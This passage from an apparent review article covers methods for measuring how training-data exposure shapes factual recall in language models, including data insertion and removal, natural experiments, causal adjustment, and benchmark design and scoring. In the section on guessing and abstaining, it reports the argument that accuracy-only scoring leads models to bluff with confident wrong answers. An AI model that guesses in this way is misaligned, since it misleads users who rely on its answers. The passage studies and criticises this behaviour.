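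Researchers can also use inserted facts to compare training methods at equal exposure. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) placed biographies of invented people between ordinary web documents and grouped the people by number of exposures. It reports that pretraining with four-bit numbers, a way to save computation, slows the learning of rare facts.

### Taking real text out

Insertion shows the effect of added text, but testing whether a model recalls a real fact because of the documents that mention it requires removing those documents. Kandpal and colleagues did this to test whether the number of relevant documents causally affects accuracy. They chose TriviaQA questions from across the range of counts and deleted every document linked to both the subject and the answer of any of these questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the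 remainder and compared it with one trained on the full corpus. Accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions with few.

Both models answer the same questions, so differences in wording, difficulty or guessability can't explain the drop. This is the best feature of the design, and it supports the view that the documents caused the recall. But deleting 30% of a corpus changes much more than the chosen facts. The deleted pages also contained related facts from which a model might infer the answers. Based on the hand check of linked documents, perhaps a third of the deleted pages stated the fact in question, so most of the deleted text may have been unnecessary. The smaller corpus could itself have caused some of the drop. Training a model after deleting a random 30%, and testing questions whose documents were not deleted, would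 help separate these effects. The design also compares only all of the linked documents with none of them, so it shows little about the shape of the recall curve in between.

Editing a shorter stretch of training is less disruptive. Nadkarni and colleagues (*Rewriting History*, 2025) replaced documents in the data used between two OLMo 2 checkpoints, then retrained the earlier checkpoint on the edited data. Replacing documents keeps the amount of training constant, and starting from a checkpoint leaves the earlier text unedited. After they removed the documents in which subject and answer appeared together, recall stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline.

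If those documents had been the model's only source for the facts, recall should have dropped to the baseline. It may not have because the search missed some documents. If a search finds half of the documents that state a fact, the other half stay in the training data, and a few dozen may be enough for a large model to learn the fact. The model may also have learned part of the fact before the starting checkpoint, from text that the edit couldn't remove, or it may have inferred or guessed the answer. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is evidence against treating a co-occurrence count as a full measure of exposure, but only weak evidence about how the model learned the facts.

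A researcher could test the first explanation by planting invented facts in the same stretch of data and checking how many of the planted documents the search finds. The facts should appear in varied wordings and use names as ambiguous as real ones. Retraining once without the planted documents that the search found, and once without any planted documents, would show how much recall the missed documents support. The researcher could test the second explanation by starting from an earlier checkpoint and seeing whether the remaining recall shrinks.

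### Before starting a run

1. **Realised exposure.** Count the copies in the actual training batches, because plans and runs differ. When Banaei and colleagues audited their run, they found that data filtering or displacement had affected a few insertions. Record each copy's wording and position, and search the rest of the corpus for other statements of the fact.

2. **Control items.** Withhold a random share of the facts, matched to the inserted ones by relation, type of answer and difficulty for the starting model. Check that no withheld fact shares a sentence or a subject with an inserted one. Test both groups in the same form, and in a control model as well.

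3. **Number of facts.** A band with 1,000 facts gives a margin of error of about three points when recall is near 50%, and a band with 100 gives about ten. Most facts should go into the low bands, where the effects are smallest and hardest to detect.

4. **Repeat runs.** For the average effect of an exposure, one run with thousands of randomly assigned facts can be enough. Two official OLMo 2 runs that differed only in data order gave never-inserted documents almost the same probability on average (a difference of 0.0001 nats per token), but single documents varied by about 0.0075, a third of the effect of one exposure. Claims about a training condition are another matter. Hubble has one model per combination of size, corpus and insertion, so the size of its dilution effect rests on single runs.

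5. **Cost.** A Hubble model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens took about 1,130 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or the equivalent spread over several, and the 8-billion-parameter version took 7,620. The whole project used about 200,000. Bordt and Pawelczyk's main run took 15 days on eight newer H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. A published run with a known data order can serve as the control and save roughly half the cost, as it did for Banaei and colleagues. Continuing from a public checkpoint is cheaper still, but it can only measure what a model learns late in training, and only for facts that the checkpoint hasn't already met.

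## Natural experiments on data coverage

Most researchers can't control a model's exposure to a fact, because they can't afford a pretraining run and released models are already trained. Exposure sometimes varies anyway, for reasons unrelated to the fact. For example, Charles Lee was head coach of the Charlotte Hornets, a basketball team, in 2024. A model whose corpus ends in 2022 has no exposure to that fact only because its developer stopped collecting text before it became true. An accidental difference like this is a natural experiment, and it can show how exposure affects recall if it meets four conditions.

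1. The cause of the difference is unrelated to how well the model would otherwise recall the facts. A newspaper's habit of writing more about famous people fails this condition.
2. The cause affects recall only through exposure. A later cutoff fails if the newer model is also larger.
3. The difference in exposure is large enough to show up in recall, and the researcher can measure it.
4. The text that states one group of facts doesn't also help the model with the comparison group.

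Differences in exposure can come from the order of the training text, the date on which a corpus ends, or disagreements between two corpora. When none of these is available, researchers use statistical adjustment. So far they have used cutoff dates and adjustment to study factual questions, but training order and corpus disagreements only to study memorised text.

### Training order

Developers usually shuffle a corpus before training on it, so the documents come in random order. Halfway through the run, the model has trained on a random half of the documents.

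Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to measure how well the eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, memorise text. Pythia's developers published a checkpoint for every 1,000 training steps. From the text between each pair of checkpoints, Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 sequences of 2,049 tokens. They took another 2,000 sequences from validation text, which the models never trained on, and recorded the log probability of every sequence at every checkpoint. They then used a method that economists call difference-in-differences:

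effect = (seen after − seen before) − (unseen after − unseen before),

where "before" is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the seen text.

In a made-up example, a model recalls 30% of a group of facts before it trains on the documents that state them, and 42% afterwards. Over the same training steps, its recall of facts it hasn't yet seen rises from 30% to 35%, perhaps because it has become better at understanding questions and guessing. The effect of the documents is 12 − 5 = 7 percentage points. With 1,000 facts in each group, and a fifth of the answers switching between right and wrong, the margin of error is about four points.

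The method assumes that the two groups would have improved by the same amount if the model had trained on neither. It also assumes that a text has no effect on the model before the model trains on it, which fails if near-copies appeared earlier in training. Lesci and colleagues reduced that risk by using the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated corpus. A researcher can test the first assumption by applying the formula to two checkpoints from before the model trained on the seen text. The result should be about zero.

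A simpler method compares seen and unseen text at a single checkpoint. It requires that the two sets be equally predictable to a model trained on neither, which they may not be. For example, developers sometimes remove duplicates from their training text but not from their validation text.

The models memorised text most strongly just after training on it, especially early in the run, when the learning rate was high. Much of that memory then faded, and by the end of the first pass through the corpus, most groups of sequences showed no statistically significant memorisation. The groups trained on last showed the most. The models may still have remembered some of the earlier text, since 100 sequences per group are too few to detect a small effect. Larger models memorised more and kept more of it, while the smallest kept nothing measurable.

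Testing facts instead of text sequences changes the design, partly because a deduplicated corpus should contain a sequence once but may state a fact in many documents scattered across the run. The chance that the model hasn't been trained on a fact by the halfway point is 50% if the fact appears in one document, 3% if it appears in five, and 0.1% if it appears in ten. The "unseen" group therefore consists almost entirely of rare facts.

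For more common facts, a researcher can compare how many times they appear in one stretch of training. If a set of facts each appear in 20 documents, then in any given tenth of a shuffled run, a fact appears in two documents on average, but about 12% of the facts don't appear at all and 13% appear in four or more. Because the facts have the same total and the order is random, fame, wording and guessability should be balanced between the groups. The researcher can then test whether recall rose more over that stretch for the facts that appeared more often. This requires the order of the training data, which Merullo and colleagues reconstructed for OLMo.

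Recall is also a percentage, so a gain of the same number of points can mean different things at different starting levels. If the unseen facts in the example had risen from 10% to 15%, the formula would still give an effect of 7 points. But that rise multiplies the odds of recall by about 1.6, and the same multiplication would take the seen facts from 30% to 40.5%, leaving an effect of only 1.5 points. The researcher can't tell from the data which calculation is right. It is safest to choose comparison facts that start at about the same level of recall, which the shuffle makes easy if the researcher also matches the facts by total count.

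If the search missed documents that paraphrase the facts, the model has already been trained on some of the "unseen" facts, and the estimated effect is too small. *LMEnt* comes closest to this design for facts. It compares checkpoints and relates the facts a model gains and loses to the passages it was trained on between them.

### Dates and cutoffs

A training cutoff seems to offer a cleaner contrast, because a model can't have been exposed to events that happened later. The design compares recall of facts from before and after the cutoff, and assumes that they are otherwise equally easy. A second model with a later cutoff can test that assumption. If it also does worse on the facts from after the first model's cutoff, those facts are probably harder for reasons other than the first cutoff.

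A model's training cutoff can be difficult to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that the release date is a hard upper limit on the cutoff for models with published parameters, but a less reliable one for models that outsiders can use only through the developer's service.

Even a correct training cutoff may be a poor guide to what a model knows. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and identified the month whose versions each model predicted best, which they call the effective cutoff. The RedPajama models were trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was around mid-2019.

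Cheng and colleagues traced the gap between models' official and effective cutoff dates to the training text. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents they found in the RedPajama corpus came from versions older than 2023. A web crawl made in 2023 includes many pages that nobody has updated for years, and deduplication programs often miss old versions of an article. The developers of one Falcon model excluded wikipedia.org from its corpus, but copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites remained. Models trained on the Pile matched their official cutoff date of March 2020 closely, because the Pile's makers had included that month's Wikipedia three times.

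The main consequence for measuring recall is that exposure declines well before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years. Suppose an event produces 100 documents in its first year and 20 in each later year. An event five years before the cutoff then has about 180 documents, and one six months before has perhaps 50. Comparing the older event with events after the cutoff overstates how suddenly exposure ends, while comparing only the newer one with them leaves a small difference in exposure. A researcher who assumes that all facts from before the cutoff have similar exposure will misread the result either way.

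Asking about the same subject before and after the cutoff removes much of the difference in fame. For example, "Who was the head coach of the Charlotte Hornets?" has different answers for 2019 and 2024, but the team and the job are the same. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) introduces ChronosAlign, a dataset of about 26,000 questions whose answers change over time, with dated answers from 2010 to 2025.

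### Models trained in date order

A point-in-time model is trained only on text from before a given date. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, saving a checkpoint for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They built the models for financial research, where a model that has read news from after the period being tested makes a trading strategy look better than it is.

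These checkpoints fix one side of the cutoff problem. Pages collected by the end of 2016 can't contain facts about what happened in 2017, unless someone predicted it, but pages collected in 2017 are full of older facts. To estimate the effect of a year's text on recall, a researcher could measure how much recall of 2017 facts rises between the 2016 and 2017 checkpoints, then subtract the change for older facts, because the later checkpoint has also had more training. Kelly and colleagues did not test factual recall, and their models still score well below unrestricted ones on some tests. The 2024 checkpoint averaged 58.1% on seven reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 of the same size.

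Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, used the checkpoints for 2017 to 2024 to look for benchmark questions covered unevenly from year to year. They measured how much the loss on each question and its right answer varied across the eight checkpoints, relative to the average loss. They expected the loss to vary less for knowledge that appears steadily on the web. When they followed six other models through training, high-variation questions ended up 7.3 points ahead of low-variation ones, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The lead shrank to 3.7 points after adjusting for average loss, and to 1.4 after further adjustments for difficulty.

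That result is odd if high variation means patchy coverage, since patchy coverage should make a fact harder to learn. How the checkpoints were trained may explain it. Su and colleagues describe eight models trained on separate yearly portions of the web, whereas Kelly and colleagues describe a single stream of text with a checkpoint at each year's end. If the second description is right, each later checkpoint has simply trained for longer. Questions that models keep improving on late in training would then show high variation across checkpoints, and other models would also improve on them late in training, regardless of how well any year's data covered them. Su and colleagues warn that their score doesn't measure prevalence directly, and it can't stand in for exposure.

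The checkpoints are better suited to testing for leaked benchmarks, because no page can contain a benchmark's questions before the benchmark exists. Su and colleagues used the benchmarks' release dates in a difference-in-differences analysis and found no sign that the right answers became more probable in checkpoints from after the release.

*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on dated facts. It compares two 6-billion-parameter models, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. One was trained on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, and the other on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order. The paper's test, KairosQA, has about 7,000 questions that include a year, such as the one about the Hornets. The model ranks up to four possible answers, and most of the wrong ones are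 correct for other years.

Each checkpoint of the ordered model did best on questions about the year just before its training text ended. The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 and scored close to chance on 2024, although its corpus ran to 2024. If the shuffled run drew evenly on its five years, it trained on about 500 billion tokens from 2024, compared with about 315 billion in the ordered run. Fabre and colleagues suggest that shuffled training favours older facts because successive crawls repeat them. The amount of text a model sees from a given year's crawl is thus a poor guide to how well it recalls that year's facts.

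Other differences between the two runs could have contributed. The ordered model's final checkpoint had trained on pages from 2025 that looked back on 2024. Fabre and colleagues also finished every checkpoint with 30,000 steps (about 126 billion tokens) at a falling learning rate, and in the ordered run this text came from the checkpoint's last year. This probably sharpened the peak, because Lesci and colleagues found that models best retain text from the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

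The test also measures more than recall. A model may have encoded the names of all the Hornets' coaches but not who held the job in which year. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) found that a model trained without dates often gave the name that was most prominent over the whole training period, while models given the dates of their training text did better on the same facts. The shuffled model's near-chance score on 2024 may come partly from mixing up the years. Asking "Has Charles Lee coached the Hornets?" without a year would help show whether the model has failed to encode that he coached the team or only when he did, as long as the test also included people who never had the job.

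Ordered training creates a problem for difference-in-differences, because the model forgets older facts as it learns new ones. Suppose recall of new facts rises from 10% to 30% between two checkpoints while recall of old facts falls from 30% to 25%. The method gives an effect of 25 points, though recall of the new facts rose by only 20. Plotting recall of facts from many years at every checkpoint would show how much of the estimate comes from forgetting.

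Even among questions about a single year, the ordered model scored higher on more popular subjects. For 2024, its free-text answers scored about 0.4 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap for the most-viewed tenth of subjects, and between 0.10 and 0.15 for the less-viewed half. KairosQA includes only the most popular 20% of eligible subjects, so the model would probably score even lower on obscure ones.

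### Two corpora

If two teams collect text independently, a fact may be common in one corpus and rare in the other. Comparing models trained on the two corpora holds the fact constant. Nik Khah compared OLMo 2 and Pythia models this way on sentences from six novels, using exact counts of each sentence in the two corpora. A sentence from the middle of *Moby-Dick* typically had about a hundred copies in OLMo 2's corpus and ten in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories had about five in OLMo 2's and fourteen in Pythia's.

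For each of 747 sentences, Nik Khah computed

loss difference = loss under OLMo 2 − loss under Pythia

count difference = log(copies in OLMo 2's corpus + 1) − log(copies in Pythia's corpus + 1).

If exposure lowers loss, sentences with a higher count difference should have a lower loss difference. Subtracting one family's loss from the other's removes the sentence's own difficulty, as long as the sentence would be equally difficult for both families given equal exposure.

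This assumption can fail for whole books. OLMo 2 may handle Melville's style better than Pythia for reasons unrelated to the number of copies of *Moby-Dick*. To remove such differences, Nik Khah also compared each sentence only with others from the same book. The table shows the rank correlations, which should be negative if exposure has an effect.

| Models | Within books | Between the six books |
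|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B | −0.084 | −0.94 |
| OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 12B | −0.065 | −0.49 |

Within books, the effect almost disappears. Nik Khah shuffled the loss differences within each book 5,000 times and found a correlation as strong as the real one in 1.6% of shuffles for the smaller pair and 6.7% for the larger. Even for the smaller pair, exposure explains less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference. The strong correlation between books is based on only six data points. If it came from memorisation, it should have grown with model size, because larger models memorise more. It shrank instead, but with so few books the change is well within the margin of error.

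The effect is probably larger at higher counts, but this design can't isolate it there. Sentences with a thousand copies or more are mostly famous lines that are common in both corpora. Across twelve such lines, the ratio between the two corpora's counts varied only about sixfold, compared with 27-fold for ordinary sentences, and every line was more common in OLMo 2's corpus.

Nobody in this literature seems to have run the two-corpus design on facts. It would work the same way, with recall in place of loss and counts of relevant documents in place of counts of copies. But counts of facts differ much less between corpora than counts of exact sentences do. At the earlier correlation of 0.95, two corpora's counts of a fact typically differ by a factor of only two. If each count were independently wrong by a factor of 1.4, the errors would make up nearly half of the variation in the differences,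 and the estimated effect of exposure would be about half its true size.

The Pythia models allow a comparison between corpora that differ by design, since their developers trained one set of models on the full Pile and another on a deduplicated version. A Wikipedia article appears three times in the full corpus and once in the deduplicated one, but the second set of models was trained for about one and a half passes over its corpus to keep the amount of training equal. The models trained on the full Pile were therefore exposed to each article about twice as often. Their exposure to pages that appear only once in the full corpus was about a third lower. Comparing how recall changes between the two sets for facts from each kind of page would give a difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of exposure on recall. Cheng and colleagues compared these two sets of models, but only on the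 predictability of Wikipedia text. Researchers would need to choose facts that few other pages state, since web copies of Wikipedia would blur the contrast.

### Statistical adjustment

When no accident has varied exposure, researchers have to measure the confounders and adjust for them. Elazar and colleagues did this for factual questions by drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it affects. The arrows run from facts about the world to how often names appear together, then to the training text, and then to the model and its answers. Standard rules then determine which variables to adjust for. The estimate uses the same kind of formula as the adjustment for fame in the first section.

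They showed in four steps that BERT and similar models lean towards the answer that appears with the subject most often.

1. For each subject, they counted the sentences in the training text that also contained each possible answer of the right type. For the web browser Safari, Apple had 269 and Google had 256.
2. They compared the most frequent answer with the next most frequent, keeping the subject and the test sentence the same.
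3. They used test sentences for which the frequent answer is right, such as "Safari is a product of", and others for which it probably isn't, such as "Safari was sold to".
4. They sorted the counts into five bands, from at most one sentence to more than a thousand, and averaged the effect over the bands.

Being the most frequent partner raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 18.5 points in the smaller of the two original BERT models. Across 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting point and data order, the effect averaged 17.8 points. It was near zero for questions about a person's occupation and almost 58 points for questions about a product's manufacturer. A RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained showed an effect of only 5.8 points, so the size of the bias depends on the model as well as the data.

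They tested the method on models with random, untrained parameters and found an effect within half a point of zero. The effect was also near zero (0.23) for a hypothetical model that always answers correctly, so the method doesn't find an effect simply because frequent answers are often correct. Neither test can detect a confounder missing from the graph.

One possible explanation for the effect is the fame of the answer. The subject's fame can't explain it, because the comparison holds the subject fixed. But the subject's most frequent partner is often a well-known name, and a model may choose well-known names for any subject. The count bands are also wide. "Paris" appears with "France" in 31,535 sentences and with "Germany" in 3,042, and the adjustment puts both pairs in the top band.

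A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the result. Elazar and colleagues left this for later work, but a rough version is simple:

bias ≈ (difference between the groups in how common the confounder is) × (its effect on the outcome).

Suppose the missing confounder is whether the answer is a household name, and that being one raises the model's chance of choosing it by 30 percentage points. Household names would then have to be 60 points more common among the most frequent partners than among the next most frequent to produce the whole 18-point effect. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a 20-point difference is easy to believe and would account for a third of the effect.

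Their estimate also concerns which answer a model gives, right or wrong, not how much recall of a true fact rises with exposure. To measure that, a researcher would replace the model's choice with recall and the frequency ranking with exposure, then adjust for fame, how guessable the answer is and the type of question. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021) gives a self-contained introduction to causal inference for anyone drawing a causal graph for the first time. The researcher should finish the graph before seeing any results, because it's easy to find adjustments that give the expected answer.

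## What factuality benchmarks can and cannot show

Few people who compare models can run experiments like these, so most rely on published benchmark scores. A factuality benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers, used to test many models. Its score depends on several things besides recall, and the benchmarks described here don't include the exposure counts that would help separate recall from the rest.

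### How four benchmarks choose and score questions

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 with 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. One person wrote each question and another answered it independently. OpenAI kept a question only if their answers agreed and at least one of four answers from its own models was wrong. A grading model labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions with fewer near-duplicates and wrong reference answers and a better balance of topics. In November 2025, Google reported 72.1% on it for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* lists SimpleQA among the tests that leading models have nearly saturated.

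AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent drafts questions from authoritative sources, discards ambiguous ones and tests the rest on models from several leading developers to make sure they are hard enough. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, the reference answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

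The current version of AA-Omniscience, from October 2026, has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

ListQA tests whether a model can recall a whole set of facts, such as every song by Bruno Mars that met certain award criteria. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, had annotators write 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with three to ten items in its answer. A program pairs each item in the model's list with the most similar item in the reference list, and a grading model judges each pair. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the model's items that are right) and recall (here, the share of the reference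 items that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the full answer has five items and a model gives four, three of them correct, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%. GPT-5.4 had the best score without step-by-step reasoning, 36.5. The models in the study are at least a generation behind the current leaders.

### What else goes into a score

A benchmark's mix of rare and common facts shifts when its makers update the questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated AA-Omniscience, it removed the questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell.

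Selecting questions that an earlier model got wrong also skews comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each know 500 of 1,000 facts, with 350 in common. If the test keeps only the 500 questions that A fails, A scores zero and B scores 30%, even though they know the same number of facts. SimpleQA's filter is much milder, since it keeps a question if at least one of four answers is wrong. But it still puts the models used for screening at a disadvantage, along with any models that have similar gaps in knowledge, so it probably exaggerates the progress of later models.

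The same filter raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. If 2% of the draft questions have a wrong reference answer, a model will be marked wrong on nearly all of them. If the model answers 60% of the other questions correctly, the share of its failed questions with a wrong reference answer is 2 / (2 + 0.4 × 98), or about 5%. These errors matter most for the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the AA-Omniscience questions, so a 2% error rate in the reference answers could account for a sixth of its apparent mistakes.

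Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 481 of their questions against the source pages and found errors in eight, or 1.7%. They also compared the grading model with human graders on 3,313 list items, and the two sets of F1 scores correlated at 0.965. Grading errors on this scale can't explain a best score below 37.

Contamination raises a score by roughly

share of questions leaked × share of those learned × share the model would otherwise miss.

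If a tenth of the questions leak into the training data and the model learns all their answers, a true score of 60% rises by 4 points and a true score of 20% rises by 8. SimpleQA's questions have been public since 2024, and SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned version, reuses them, so it has the same risk.

Artificial Analysis tested for contamination by comparing scores on public and private questions. Across 86 models, net scores (defined below) on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence against widespread leakage but weak evidence about any one model, because a single model that gained 10 points from leaked questions would raise the average public score by only about 0.1 points.

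ListQA scores also depend on how well a model organises its answer. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave models the Wikipedia page behind each question, scores rose by 34 to 65 points, with Claude Opus 4.6 going from 34.6 to 84.7. Most of the failures without the page therefore came from models not producing the facts. The 15 points that Opus still lost must come from reading, formatting or grading. The page also changed the ranking, as the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 trailed GPT-5.4 mini by 11 points without it and led by almost 5 with it.

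Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe the main problem as missing knowledge, but their test can't distinguish a fact that the model never encoded from one that it failed to retrieve. The WikiProfile results suggest that retrieval failures account for much of the gap in leading models. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also found that every model did better on timeless questions than on questions with a date range, and concluded that text repeated more often in training is easier to recall. But they didn't count how often any text was repeated, and a date range makes a question harder in itself because the model has to know when each item happened.

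### Guessing and abstaining

Jackson and colleagues count the correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstaining (a) responses and calculate

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, not the chance that a given answer is false.

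In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort.

A spring comparison on the older question set shows most clearly how models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they guess. GPT-5.5's accuracy and the three models' hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the models' net scores come from an earlier version of its *AA-Omniscience* page. The other figures in the table follow from these. They are percentages of all questions, except in the last two columns.

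| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36% | 26 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5's share of wrong answers was 15 percentage points higher. Gemini may have known slightly more. If it had guessed on the 22% of questions it did not answer (fourth column) and got a fifth of them right, its accuracy would have been about 60%. Accuracy therefore understates the knowledge of a model that often abstains.

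A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 20%, or 10 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it did not answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 50% (10 of 20), although it makes as many mistakes as before. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply a rate of about 57%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in the table, but it answered only about 12% of the newer questions wrongly.

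A low rate does not imply much knowledge either. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a model with under 2 billion parameters. On an older version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero. Its net score, also zero, would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested.

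Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary accuracy scores encourage models to guess. If a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know", guessing can only help, so developers who train for high scores get models that bluff. They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, a model with a probability q of being right should answer only when

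q − k × (1 − q) > 0, which means q > k / (1 + k).

To maximize its expected score, a model should always answer if there is no penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is 1 point, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if the penalty is 9 points, when it is more than 90% sure.

They also connect guessing to exposure. If 20% of the birthdays in a training corpus appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because arbitrary dates follow no pattern it could learn. Any model that doesn't abstain will therefore give more wrong answers on a benchmark with more rare facts.

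Many users arguably care about the total number of right answers. Someone who can check an answer in seconds loses little from a wrong one and gets nothing from an abstention. GPT-5.5 was the best of the three models for this user. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtakes GPT-5.5 once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about a tenth of the value of a right one, and Claude Opus 4.7 overtakes GPT-5.5 once it reaches about two thirds. A nurse looking up a dose should set the penalty far above either figure. Artificial Analysis includes both accuracy and avoiding hallucination in its overall index of model capability, and gives accuracy twice the weight.

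The reply is sound, but it doesn't address the point about training. A developer's users differ in how much errors matter to them, and a single score with no penalty for errors pushes the developer to build for those who mind errors least. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and abstaining responses would let each reader decide how heavily to penalize errors.

### Subjects that fixed lists leave out

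A fixed list of questions tests only what its makers thought to ask, however it is scored. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) let the models choose the subjects instead. They had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush from memory, then an article about each suitable subject it had linked to, and so on for about a million articles.

In a random sample checked against Wikipedia, only 56.7% of the subjects had pages. For those subjects, a grading model compared individual claims with the Wikipedia text. It judged that the text supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 30.5%.

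The share of claims neither supported nor contradicted grew as the model moved away from its starting subject, Vannevar Bush. In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a demonstration paper by the same team, every sampled subject one link from Bush had a Wikipedia page, and the page supported 94% of the claims. Six links away, 51% of subjects had pages and support fell to 56%, while contradictions stayed at about 1%.

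Saeed and Razniewski contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The comparison is weak because every answer to a multiple-choice question can be marked right or wrong, and some of the unsettled claims must be true. The low rate of contradictions is also hard to interpret, since a false claim about an obscure person often contradicts nothing on a Wikipedia page. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that some of the subjects may not exist.

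The result on coverage is firmer. A benchmark built from Wikipedia, like ListQA or PopQA, misses more than two fifths of the subjects this model chose to write about. Models also choose different subjects. When GPT-5-mini, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model each started from Vannevar Bush and wrote roughly 120,000 articles, only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections.

This method can't replace a question list because it has no fixed set of facts to use as a denominator. A model that never mentions Dante's birthplace may still know it, and a model can look accurate by writing only about what it knows well. The method is better for finding subjects that a benchmark should add.

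### Inferring a model's size from obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li reasons that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as the year a small museum opened, and has to store it. Storage takes parameters, so the number of such facts a model knows should reveal its size.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. Most of the harder questions ask for details of places and institutions from Wikidata, or for the field of a computer scientist and one item of their work. A wrong answer and a refusal both score zero. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The published estimates imply

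accuracy ≈ 24% + 15.9 points × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

The fitted line between model size and accuracy explains 91% of the variance in accuracy, and it can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That threefold error in either direction corresponds to only 8 points of accuracy.

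Li acknowledges that the method, which estimates a model's size from its factual accuracy, assumes roughly similar training data across models. If one developer's corpus covers obscure facts unusually well and this raises accuracy by 8 points, the method would estimate the model at three times its real size.

The open models suggest that such differences exist. Li predicted each model's size from a line fitted to the other 92. The predictions were 3.5 to 4.2 times too large for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, and 0.3 to 0.4 times the real size for several small Qwen models. *Predictable Confabulations* found a gap in the same direction for scholarly references. Training after pretraining could also contribute, and Li suspects it did in the worst case, a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model whose predicted size was seven times too large.

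Li's own analysis of the questions also shows how much coverage matters. After adjusting for the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the subject, models knew the founding years of journals about 20 points more often than expected and those of towns about 31 points less often. Li's explanation is that citations repeat journal details across the web, whereas a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. If so, training on more academic papers will raise a model's score without adding parameters.

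Leaving out one model at a time is a limited test of this assumption because other models from the same developer stay in the fit. Most developers of the closed models have few or no models in the fit, so leaving out all of one developer's models at a time would match their case more closely.

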